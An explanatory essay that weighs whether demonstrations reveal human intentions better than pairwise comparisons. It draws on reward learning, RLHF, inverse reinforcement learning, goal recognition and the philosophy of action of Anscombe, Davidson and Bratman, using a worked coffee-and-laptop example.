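# Whether demonstrations capture intentions that pairwise comparisons cannot

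## Two kinds of data and the claim about them

People who build AI systems often struggle to write down what they want a system to do. A rule such as "bring the coffee quickly" leaves out most of what a person cares about, so a program can follow it exactly and still do something the person doesn't want. Engineers therefore collect data from people and have a program infer from it what they want. Two kinds of data are especially common. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, or of what the person produced by doing it. A pairwise comparison is a person's judgement of which of two options is better. Engineers use both to train robots and the language models behind chatbots.

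Researchers often treat demonstrations as closer than comparisons to what a person has in mind. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), for example, write of "the underlying human intent that demonstrations represent" in *GIFT*, which presents a method for teaching robots. A comparison seems to convey less, since it records only a choice between A and B. The idea that demonstrations capture intentions and comparisons cannot is plausible enough that people rarely spell it out, but it combines several claims that need different evidence. Intention here means what a person is aiming at in acting or has decided to do, including both the end and the chosen means.

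### The coffee and the laptop

A person carries a full cup of coffee from the kitchen to a desk. The short way would take the cup over an open laptop on a table, so the person goes the long way round.

Robotics laboratories have used versions of this scene for years. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues had people push a robot arm while it moved, and one of the three tasks was to keep the arm away from a laptop. Mehta and Losey used the laptop again in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). They distinguished two things the robot had to learn, which goal to reach and how to move there.

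A film of the trip would be a demonstration. It would show where the cup ended up, the detour, the walker's speed and the angle of the cup. It would also show many details that didn't matter to the walker, such as which foot went first.

Suppose instead that someone photographs the cup on the desk after two trips, one by each route, and asks the person which photograph is better. The photographs don't show which route the cup travelled. The person may still prefer one, perhaps because the cup is further from the edge of the desk, but not because of anything to do with the laptop. Researchers collect comparisons like this in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), where people see two single states and say which they prefer.

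If the person sees two films, one of each trip, instead of the photographs, they still give one mark for A or B but can base it on the laptop. This is closer to common practice in robotics and games. In the experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), people watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose one, called them equally good, or declined to compare them. Clips that short show movement but seldom a whole task, so one second of the coffee trip might include the detour but not the desk.

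### From records to scores

A film of the whole trip records a trajectory, which is the full sequence of situations and actions from start to end. A fragment is part of a trajectory. To learn from such records, a program usually represents what the person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The trajectory's score is the sum of these numbers.

Suppose a reward function for the coffee gives 10 points when the cup reaches the desk, and subtracts half a point for each second of walking and 2.5 points for passing the cup over the laptop. The long way takes eight seconds and scores 10 − 4 = 6. The short way takes five seconds but passes over the laptop, so it scores 10 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 5.

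People do not choose the higher-scoring option every time, so researchers need a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

exp(beta r(A)) / (exp(beta r(A)) + exp(beta r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores and beta, the rationality parameter, is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. With scores of 6 and 5 and beta at 1, the person picks the film of the long way about 73 percent of the time. With beta at 3 the figure is 95 percent, and with beta at zero it is 50, a coin toss. Only the difference between the scores counts; adding 100 to both changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings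 predicts how often one beats the other.

Learning runs the rule backwards. The program sees the choices and looks for scores that would make those choices likely.

Inverse reinforcement learning likewise infers a reward function from demonstrations, using an assumption about how the person chooses actions. Take two candidate reward functions for the coffee. The first is the function above, and the second is identical except that it has no penalty for passing over the laptop, which raises the short way to 7.5 and leaves the long way at 6. If those are the only two routes and beta is 1, the probability of taking the long way is 73 percent under the first candidate and 18 percent under the second. A learner that starts with even odds and sees one trip by the long way should then assign about 80 percent probability to the first candidate, in which the laptop matters.

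One trip rarely settles which reward function is right, because there are usually more than two candidates. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same observed behaviour. A function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, since it makes no action better than another.

If the person had instead watched films of the two trips and picked the long one, the learner would have reached the same 80 percent, because the options were the same. This counts against the view that the two kinds of data differ in nature. Jeon and colleagues base their account on this point. They treat a comparison as a choice between two trajectories and a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have taken. The formula for a demonstration has the same numerator as the Bradley-Terry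 rule, but its denominator sums over every available trajectory instead of two.

A choice from a larger set of options can be much more informative. In one of Jeon and colleagues' illustrations, a robot crosses a grid with a rug on it. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one over it, that comparison rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also gives information about the goal, because some of the paths the person could have chosen never reach it.

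Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the larger set of options also brings a risk, because nobody writes it down and the learner has to guess what it contains. With two films, the rejected option is recorded. If the learner assumes that a person rejected the short way when they never noticed it, it will infer too much from the detour.

Both candidate functions give each of the two photographs 10 points. Each function therefore predicts an even chance of either answer, so the answer doesn't help the learner choose between the two functions.

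### Language models

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then adapt it to follow instructions, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a good answer, written by an expert or sometimes by a stronger model, that includes a short, polite draft the student could send. The model assigns a probability to each successive piece of that answer, and training adjusts the model to make the whole answer more probable, without considering the answer's purpose.

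Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually starts from the fine-tuned model. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In the professor example, the losing answer advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a learned program that scores outputs. They adjust it to make people's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry rule. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model.

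Standard practice uses both kinds of data, and Zeng and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that models that stop at supervised fine-tuning tend to perform worse, partly because a reward model can guide a model towards answers better than any in the examples. The second is that example answers usually cost more to collect than comparisons.

Demonstrations in this setting differ from the film of the coffee trip because the expert's reply is a finished output. It does not show what the expert tried first, crossed out or decided to leave unsaid. In that respect a written example is closer to a photograph of the cup, although the wording of a reply shows many more of its author's choices than the position of a cup does.

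### The argument in premises

The case for the popular claim goes roughly like this:

1. An intention has structure that a ranking of outcomes lacks. It includes an end, a chosen means and often an order of steps.
2. Acting on an intention displays that structure.
3. A comparison reports only a ranking of finished outputs.

So demonstrations carry something that comparisons cannot.

The first premise belongs to the philosophy of action, and most philosophers who write about intention would accept some version of it. The coffee example gives it intuitive support. The person who goes round the laptop and the person who reaches straight over it both rank "cup on desk" above "cup in kitchen", but they have decided to do different things.

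The claim that action displays the structure is only partly true. Anyone watching the film can see the detour, but not its purpose. Amin and colleagues use this same case. A robot that learns from people keeping coffee away from a laptop may conclude that it should avoid laptops, when the people meant to keep liquids away from anything water can damage. The walker might also have wanted to pass the window. An observer has to infer which parts of an action the person chose for a reason.

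The third premise fails first. It is true of the photographs and fairly accurate for ranked answers in language models, but it is false of the two films. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people most commonly compare fragments of trajectories, though they can also compare single states. People who watch such fragments respond to how something was done. When five volunteers compared clips for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip in some pairs, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect.

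The argument also compares two kinds of data that differ in two ways. Someone filmed on a trip is acting, while someone choosing between photographs is judging, and the film shows the whole trip while the photographs show only its result. If the film is more informative, either difference could be the cause. A fair test of the popular claim keeps the amount shown the same, by comparing the film of the trip with a choice between two films, or the expert's written reply with a choice between two written replies.

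A defender of the claim could narrow it to comparisons of finished outputs, which would make it much easier to support but much less interesting. Alternatively, they could argue that even a choice between complete films leaves something out, such as the person's commitment to the plan or the reason for it. They would then have to show that a demonstration includes what the choice leaves out.

### The strong claim and the modest claim

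The strong claim is that no number of comparisons, of any kind, could reveal what demonstrations reveal about intentions. One good counterexample would refute it. Anyone defending it has to name a feature of intention that demonstrations reveal and that every possible set of comparisons would leave undetermined.

The modest claim is that demonstrations reveal more about intention than comparisons do, given how people usually collect both. Because this claim is about practice, it could be true of robot arms and false of chatbots. Kaufmann and colleagues lend it some support. They observe that each comparison conveys relatively little information, and that feedback from someone who only watches often cannot be as dense as feedback from someone who acts. But they also note that some tasks cannot be demonstrated well, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from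 a machine. In language modelling, the prevailing view leans towards comparisons as the essential ingredient. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to correct that view in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* by learning a reward model from demonstrations alone.

The modest claim also needs to specify a unit, because demonstrations may provide more information per item but less per hour of human effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, against 31.7 for a separate group who guided a robot by hand to correct it. Each group had only twelve people, but the gap is large. If someone can collect many comparisons with the effort of one demonstration, it matters little which single item is more informative.

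### What "capture" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "capture", which people use in three senses.

In one sense, data capture an intention if an unlimited supply of them would rule out every other intention. A thousand films of the coffee trip, all with coffee and the same laptop on the same table, would fit both "avoid laptops" and "keep liquids away from electronics." A single film of the same person carrying a dry notebook straight over the laptop would rule out the first. More films of the same scene would not help, which is why *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies ways to vary the environment in which an expert demonstrates. The strong claim uses "capture" in this sense, and the theorems on unlimited data address it directly.

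In another sense, data capture an intention if a small amount makes the right reading likely. The jump from even odds to 80 percent after one trip is an example. This kind of capture depends heavily on which rival readings the learner considers and on how many of them vary together. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In their simulations, with a cup next to the laptop, none of the trained models learned from the arm's movements that the laptop was what to avoid. When the experimenters kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned this. The modest claim is about this kind of capture, and the result suggests that the choice of scene can matter as much as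 the choice between demonstrations and comparisons.

The remaining sense concerns the learning method. A program may make no use of the detour's purpose, even if the film shows the detour and any human viewer would understand it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, contrasts inverse reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning, which learns a direct mapping from situations to actions. A robot that has cloned the coffee trip reproduces the detour. If someone moves the laptop onto the long route, the robot may well carry the cup over it, whereas a robot that had inferred a penalty for passing over laptops could plan a new path. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to text, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can extract a reward function from the same answers that fine-tuning only imitates.

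Comparisons can lose information in the same way. If a person watches two whole films but the reward model receives only the last frame of each, the reward model cannot take account of the laptop, even though the person's judgement did.

Amin and colleagues' own method makes the division between the two kinds of data seem even less clear. To infer what a person meant, they give a language model the person's demonstrations and trajectories in the same scenes that the person did not prefer, and ask it what distinguishes them. The method arrives at "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics" by comparing better and worse trajectories.

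## What an intention is, beyond a preference

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, and whether it has structure that a ranking of outcomes lacks depends on the answer. Some hold that a detailed enough description of a person's desires and beliefs fully describes their intentions.

### One action, many descriptions

Much of the modern debate starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which proposes that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. This sense asks for the person's reason for acting. If someone knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump, the face explains the accident but wasn't their reason for doing anything. The question also fails to apply if the person can truthfully answer "I was not aware I was doing that," though it does apply if the answer is "for no particular reason."

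A single action has many true descriptions, and the person doing it may know only some of them. A man sawing a plank may not know that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, but if he doesn't know the plank is Smith's, that action is intentional only under the first description.

In Anscombe's best-known example, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone else has poisoned the source and told him so. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has calculated that better rulers will take over if the chiefs die. In the version where the man goes along with the plot, he can explain that he is moving his arm up and down to pump, pumping to fill the house's water supply, and filling it to poison the people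 inside.

Anscombe calls this series of four descriptions the A–D order. Each step is a means to the next, and the last gives the intention with which the man acts under any of the earlier descriptions. He could also explain that he wants better people in power. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his answers can refer to the future, beyond anything he is doing now.

He is also contracting muscles whose names he doesn't know, his arm is casting a face-like shadow on a rockery, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm. He could say he hadn't noticed any of this. A film would record the shadow and the clicks as faithfully as the pumping, but it wouldn't show which descriptions he was acting under or how they were ordered. If he knew about the poison but was only doing his job, the poisoning would be a side effect he foresaw, and his arm might move in exactly the same way.

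Anscombe's test for whether someone does one thing in order to bring about another is that they cannot keep this intention while accepting that the action won't have that result. Suppose the person carrying the coffee learns that the laptop on the table is a cardboard dummy. If they still go the long way round, either the detour has become a habit or it was never meant to protect the laptop.

Anscombe still thought that we can often read intentions from behaviour. She remarks that naming what a man is actually doing gives us a strong chance of saying something true about his intentions. Someone who is crossing the road usually intends to cross it. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, adds that a casual observer can tell that a man is catching a bus or buying a ticket, but usually needs background knowledge or questioning to discover his further intentions. In the pump example,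 a passer-by could see the man pumping and perhaps guess that he was filling the cistern, but could not see the plot.

### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. The man at the pump doesn't have to watch his arm to find out that he is pumping. To show how this knowledge differs from an observer's, she describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but mistakes are corrected differently. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, he should change what is in the basket. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective should change the record.

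A program that learns from demonstrations has a record of what a person did, like the detective's list. Even an accurate record can differ from what the person meant to do, because people make mistakes. Suppose someone carrying coffee is filmed stumbling and spilling a little. A robot trained to copy the film has no reason to treat the spill as a mistake. If the person then compares that film with one of a trip without a spill, they will pick the second, because they can check both against what they meant to do. In this case, the comparison is a better guide to the intention than the demonstration.

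Anscombe's claim about knowledge has apparent exceptions. The philosopher Donald Davidson described someone trying to make ten carbon copies on a typewriter and doubting that all ten will come out. If they do, the typist made them intentionally without knowing it at the time. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, adds cases of self-deception, in which people have false beliefs about why they act. People's own accounts may therefore be more reliable about what they are doing than about why.

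### Belief plus desire

Davidson's 1963 account became the main rival to Anscombe's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he held that a person acts for a reason when a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it together cause the action. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. In this early account, to give the intention with which Larry went was to describe his trip in terms of that desire and belief, not to identify a further state of mind.

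Causation matters because people often have more than one desire that would make sense of what they do. Larry may have gone to Gus for a haircut while also wanting a bottle of cream soda and believing that Gus sells it. Davidson argued that the haircut is Larry's reason because the desire and belief about the haircut caused the trip, and those about the soda didn't. A complete list of Larry's preferences and beliefs would include the soda, so we couldn't tell from it why he went. Likewise, the person carrying the coffee may want both to keep the laptop dry and to enjoy the view from the window on the long route.

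A person's desire and belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Some philosophers respond that the desire must keep guiding the movement for it to be intentional, and others think the problem can't be solved.

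By 1978 Davidson had accepted that intentions for the future don't fit his earlier account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. There is no action yet to describe in terms of a desire and a belief, or to record, so demonstrations can only provide evidence of such an intention once the person has begun to act on it.

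### Plans

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts from intentions for the future and treats them as parts of plans. People decide in advance what they will do and organise other activities around that decision, which lets them achieve things they couldn't by deciding moment by moment.

On this view, an intention settles what to do. Someone choosing between two routes weighs one against the other, and normally stops once they have decided. People also have to plan how to carry out an intention, because plans begin incomplete. Someone who intends to see a dentist on Friday has to work out when to phone and how to get there, whereas someone who merely wishes for clean teeth doesn't. An intention also rules out conflicting options, so the person who intends to see the dentist turns down a lunch at the same time.

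Much of the evidence for an intention lies in what people prepare for and what they turn down, often well before the main action. A clip of one or two seconds can show little of this. A long demonstration would show more, such as a person clearing space on a desk before fetching coffee.

### Desire, preference, goal and prediction

Desires can conflict in a way that rational intentions can't. In Bratman's example, he wants to play basketball today and wants to finish a paper today, and knows he can't do both. He can rationally have both desires, but he would be making a mistake if he intended to do both.

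Preferences are harder to separate from intentions, because choosing an option looks like preferring it. Bratman points out that people sometimes have to settle on one of several options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe. Suppose the left and right ways round the laptop are equally long, safe and pleasant. If the person settles on the left, they intend to go left but don't prefer it.

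A program that treats choices as evidence of preferences will mistake a settled plan for a preference. Suppose a person routinely takes the left of two routes but, shown films of both, would call them equally good. The program starts with even odds between two possibilities, that the left route scores one point more than the right and that the two score the same. With the rationality parameter at 1, the chance of a trip on the left is 73 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. One trip on the left therefore raises the probability that the person prefers that route to 59 percent, and ten trips raise it to 98 percent. Only the mismatch between the trips and the comparison suggests that the person has a settled plan without a preference.

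Bratman describes a stranger case, in which someone pursues a goal without intending to achieve it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to steer a missile into a target in each. Both games are difficult, and there is a reward for hitting either target. He knows the machines shut down if both missiles are about to hit, so he can't hit both targets. It still makes sense to try for each, because that improves his chance of hitting one. But he can't rationally intend to hit each one when he knows he can't hit both, and he has no more reason to intend one than the other. Bratman concludes that he has neither intention. If he does hit target 1, he still hits it intentionally, because he was aiming at that target in particular and used his skill to hit it.

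Someone who aims at something has usually settled on doing it, but here the player aims at each target without having settled on hitting it. If the machines were unconnected, he could rationally intend to hit both targets, yet a film of him playing could look identical. The two cases differ in what he believes about the machines, which the film doesn't show.

The sentence "I am going to fail this exam" can express a prediction or an intention. Speaks explains that a student predicting failure will give evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the class, while one who intends to fail will give a reason for wanting to, such as annoying their parents. In Bratman's harder case, he intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, but he still plans to. If he forgets,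 a record of the ride will show him going straight home, and a program that learns to predict his rides will learn nothing about the bookstore.

### Whether a rich enough ranking would do

These distinctions support the argument that preferences can't stand in for intentions. People can prefer things they never set out to do. Someone may think all their life that living by the sea would be better than living inland, and never take a step towards moving. People also intend to do things they dislike as a means to an end. A patient books an appointment for a painful filling, even though they would choose an afternoon at home over one at the dentist.

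The best reply is that these rankings leave too much out. The patient prefers an afternoon at the dentist followed by healthy teeth to an afternoon at home followed by toothache. The person who dreams of the sea may rank moving there, with the loss of money and friends, below staying put. If the ranking covers whole courses of action, with their means and consequences, and accounts for which ones the person believes are possible, the intended course should rank first. Bratman lists Audi, Beardsley and Churchland among the philosophers who explicitly reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on action names Sinhababu as a recent defender of the view that only beliefs and desires are needed.

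This reply matters for the strong claim because people can rank whole courses of action by comparing films of them. If the reply is right, enough comparisons, together with the person's beliefs, would determine every intention, including the chosen means.

The reply works well for the dentist and the sea, but less well for ties. The left and right routes tie for first in the ranking, yet the person intends to go left. Deciding to go left may create a small preference for it, since changing one's mind takes effort, but that preference exists because of the intention, so the intention can't consist of it.

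Another option is to add a belief, so that intending to do something means wanting to do it and believing that one will. H. P. Grice proposed a similar account, with a special notion of "willing" in place of desire. Bratman objects that he can intend to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will. Requiring only a belief that one is more likely than not to act causes a different problem. Bratman argues that if it is rational to intend each of two things, it should not be irrational to intend both. But two actions can each be likely when doing both is not. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they will stop at the bookstore and an independent 60 percent chance that they will phone a friend that evening should think there is only a 36 percent chance that they will do both.

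Bratman calls his case against the reduction "only indirect", because it depends on how convincing his own theory of plans is. The dispute remains open, but the result for the premise about structure is fairly clear. The premise holds against rankings of end results, because they leave out means. When the rankings cover whole courses of action and are combined with beliefs, the premise depends on cases such as ties, where the person doesn't mind which option they end up with. These cases matter to anyone trying to help, because a robot that clears the path on the right is no use to someone who has settled on going left.

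### Preferences in AI alignment

Much AI research uses preferences to represent what people want without settling this dispute. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist". It holds that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, and that AI systems should aim to satisfy the preferences of one person or of many people combined. According to the Munich research institute IEAI (2026), most widely deployed systems still rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences also matches their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

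Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preference is a "thin" concept, which orders two options but leaves out why one is better. They argue that without the reasons, a program is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new situations in ways the person would endorse. They also complain that researchers use "reward" for preferences, goals, desires and intentions alike. Researchers often represent an intention as a reward function, although Bratman and others had already represented intentions as partial plans.

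Their discussion of reward functions also bears on the idea that a rich enough ranking could replace intentions. A reward function that adds up numbers for individual steps can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of each step includes the earlier promise. A utility function that scores whole sequences of events can, but it can also fit almost any behavior. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains this by valuing apples more than oranges. Another gives a point to that exact sequence of purchases and nothing to any other. Both fit the purchases, but the second doesn't help predict what the person will buy next.

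A ranking of whole trips with the coffee has the same weakness. It can put the observed detour at the top without representing that the detour was for the sake of the laptop, so it gives no guidance when someone moves the laptop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a list of comparisons between entire histories of the world would take up enormous space and offer little guidance in new situations.

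They also argue that people sometimes have no preference. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. People in this position still make decisions, and someone who decides to emigrate then has an intention and many problems to solve in carrying it out. This case is harder for anyone reducing intentions to preferences than the choice between two equally good routes round a table, because the decision matters enormously to the person making it.

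Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique gives no special support to demonstrations, because they criticise inverse reinforcement learning along with RLHF. Both methods use a reward function to explain what people do or choose. They warn that decisions alone may provide too little information about the concepts people apply when making them. They suggest modelling how a person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs those evaluations where possible, and then decides. They think language models could supply approximate meanings for concepts such as helpfulness, within a more structured model of how people think.

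### What the data would have to contain

To reveal the intention behind the coffee trip, data would have to provide evidence of the person's goal, means and beliefs, and of the reason for the detour. The goal is to get the cup to the desk. A photograph of the cup on the desk shows that it got there, but not that anyone was trying to get it there. Evidence of the means has to indicate that the person chose the detour to get the cup there safely.

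Beliefs matter because the film could look the same if the person had never noticed the laptop. When the person chooses between films, they can also see the laptop on the screen even if they missed it during the trip. Their choice then reflects what they want now that they know about the laptop. That may be more useful to a robot, but it is not evidence of what they intended at the time.

The person's reason depends partly on what they would have done if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on action gives a similar case, in which Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, she ate it for her health. The equivalent test for the coffee is to remove the laptop and leave the window where it is. The person could then make another trip, or choose between films of the two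 routes through the changed room. They could also answer Anscombe's question directly, and some researchers ask people to state their reasons as well as to act or choose.

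## Inferring a goal from what someone does

The argument for demonstrations depends on the premise that people show the structure of an intention when they act on it. Goals are the easiest part of that structure to test. Computer scientists have written programs that infer goals from behaviour since the 1980s, and psychologists have measured how well people, including toddlers, do it.

### From plan libraries to planners

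Plan recognition means inferring an agent's goal or plan from the actions observed so far. Goal recognition infers only the goal. Early programs relied on a plan library, which lists the goals people might have and the steps that lead to each. Suppose a cook sends an assistant for two raw eggs. The eggs would serve equally well for a frittata or a soufflé, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). A program with a library of recipes finds every recipe that uses eggs. Kautz and Allen's 1986 theory let a program draw conclusions from all the matching plans together, so it could infer that the cook was making an egg dish without guessing which one.

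Someone has to write the library, though, and the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that this is tedious and that the result may be incomplete. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner. A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and the effects of each possible action, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Their method keeps a candidate goal only if one of the most efficient plans for it includes the observed actions.

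The 2009 method was too strict, because one unnecessary step could make it rule out the true goal. In an example from their next paper, an agent on a grid reaches one of six marked cells by a path that isn't the shortest way to any of them. The method rejects all six, including the cell where the agent ends up.

### A rule based on wasted effort

The following year Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave each goal a probability instead. For observed actions O and a candidate goal G, their rule is

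P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(beta D))

where D is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions, minus the cost of the cheapest plan for G that doesn't. Beta is again the rationality parameter. If the observed actions are a good way to reach G, D is negative and the probability is high.

Suppose a kitchen has two doors, and someone carries a cup of coffee out through the left one. They may be heading for the desk or the sofa. The desk is six steps away through the left door and eight through the right, so D is −2. The sofa is eight steps away through the left door and six through the right, so D is +2. With beta at 1, the probability of using the left door is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, for someone going to the desk, and about 0.12 for someone going to the sofa. An observer who thought the goals equally likely beforehand should now give the desk a probability of 0.88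 and the sofa 0.12. If the observer had thought the sofa nine times as likely as the desk, the sofa would still be slightly more likely, at 0.55.

Ramírez and Geffner use an example to explain why they compare the observed actions with the best plan that avoids them, instead of just checking whether the actions waste effort. An agent that can move only horizontally or vertically starts by moving up. One possible goal is directly above it, and the others are above it to the left and right. Moving up wastes no effort for any of these goals. But an agent heading for a side goal could equally well have started sideways, so the move favours the middle goal, where starting sideways would have wasted effort.

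In the grid example, three of the six cells are at first the most likely goals. Later, one of those three and a fourth cell are the most likely, and after eleven steps the agent's actual destination is the single most likely goal. The rule can therefore handle detours that the earlier method could not.

The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry rule, with each plan's cost lowering its score. A learner would therefore reach the same 0.88 if the person had instead been shown two clips, as in the coffee trip example, and picked the one showing the left door.

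Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that considering only the best plan of each kind is an approximation. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, D is zero and the rule gives those actions a probability of one half. Someone choosing among the four plans with equal probability would produce them only a quarter of the time. Jeon and colleagues' formula for demonstrations avoids this by summing over all the available trajectories, but that takes far more computation.

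Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a tenth of the actions visible and a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the true word was always among those rated most likely, but an average of six words tied for that rating. With every action visible, the average was 1.13. In a kitchen problem, the program had to infer whether someone was making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects and appliances they used. Even with all the observable actions, an average of 1.47 of the three meals tied as most likely. A complete demonstration is therefore usually enough to identify the goal from a short list, but a few scattered actions often leave several candidates.

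### How people judge goals

Baker and colleagues developed a similar idea, which they call inverse planning, as a theory of how people understand each other. An observer has a rough model of how someone with a given goal would plan, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions. The probability of each goal is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that someone with that goal would act as observed. The theory assumes that people usually take efficient steps, and beta again controls how often they don't.

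Three experiments tested this by showing people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The dot was described as an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people watched the alien move towards one of three marked places. The animation paused before it arrived, and they rated how likely each place was to be the goal. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and rated how likely it was that the alien had each goal in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien complete up to four trips and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

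The researchers compared these ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that an agent is heading for whatever it has just moved towards. The table shows how closely each correlates with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Assumption about the agent | Goal during the trip | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
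| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| May stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading for what it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb does almost as well as the best planning model because most paths point fairly clearly to one goal. The rule fails when the latest steps are ambiguous but the earlier ones are not. In some mazes, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, and its latest steps then fitted goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien going to B would have used the gap. The alien's current position alone would not show that it had not used the gap.

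The third experiment tested the more general problem that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour. If someone makes a small detour on the way home, an observer can always suppose that they wanted to visit that exact spot. Baker and colleagues' model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, so it infers an extra stop only when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh this. A large detour is stronger evidence than a small one, and several trips through the same place from different starting points are stronger still. People's ratings followed the same pattern.

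These correlations measure how well the models predict human judgements, not whether those judgements were right, since the experimenters drew the paths and the dots had no goals. Given these results, people probably infer goals from behaviour in roughly this way, at least in mazes. How accurately they would infer a real person's goals depends on how closely that person's planning resembles the model.

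### How long a goal can stay hidden

Sometimes a demonstration gives no information about the goal, however well the observer reasons. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure this with worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take along an efficient path without revealing its goal.

Suppose the kitchen has only one door, which opens onto a hallway four steps long. At the end, the desk is to the left and the sofa to the right. The worst-case distinctiveness is four, because every plan for either goal includes those four steps. A film that stops at the end of the hallway therefore doesn't change the observer's odds for either goal, and a thousand such films wouldn't either. Comparisons between clips from the hallway wouldn't help, and many clips in preference experiments last only a second or two.

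The measure depends on the layout and the possible goals, so a researcher can calculate it before anyone acts. Keren and colleagues use it to decide how to change a setting so that agents reveal their goals earlier. A new door straight from the kitchen to the sofa would reduce the hallway's measure from four to zero, because someone going to the sofa would no longer enter the hallway. Someone recording demonstrations can also change the setting, much as Ngui and colleagues did when they moved the laptop to show what the robot should avoid.

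The figure describes the worst case, so a particular person may show their goal sooner. They may also take longer, because the original definition assumes efficient paths, which people don't always take. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) calls this assumption a weakness of earlier work and replaces it with models of behaviour learned from data. People who demonstrate in order to teach can also make their goal clearer on purpose, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) gives automated planners a way to do the same.

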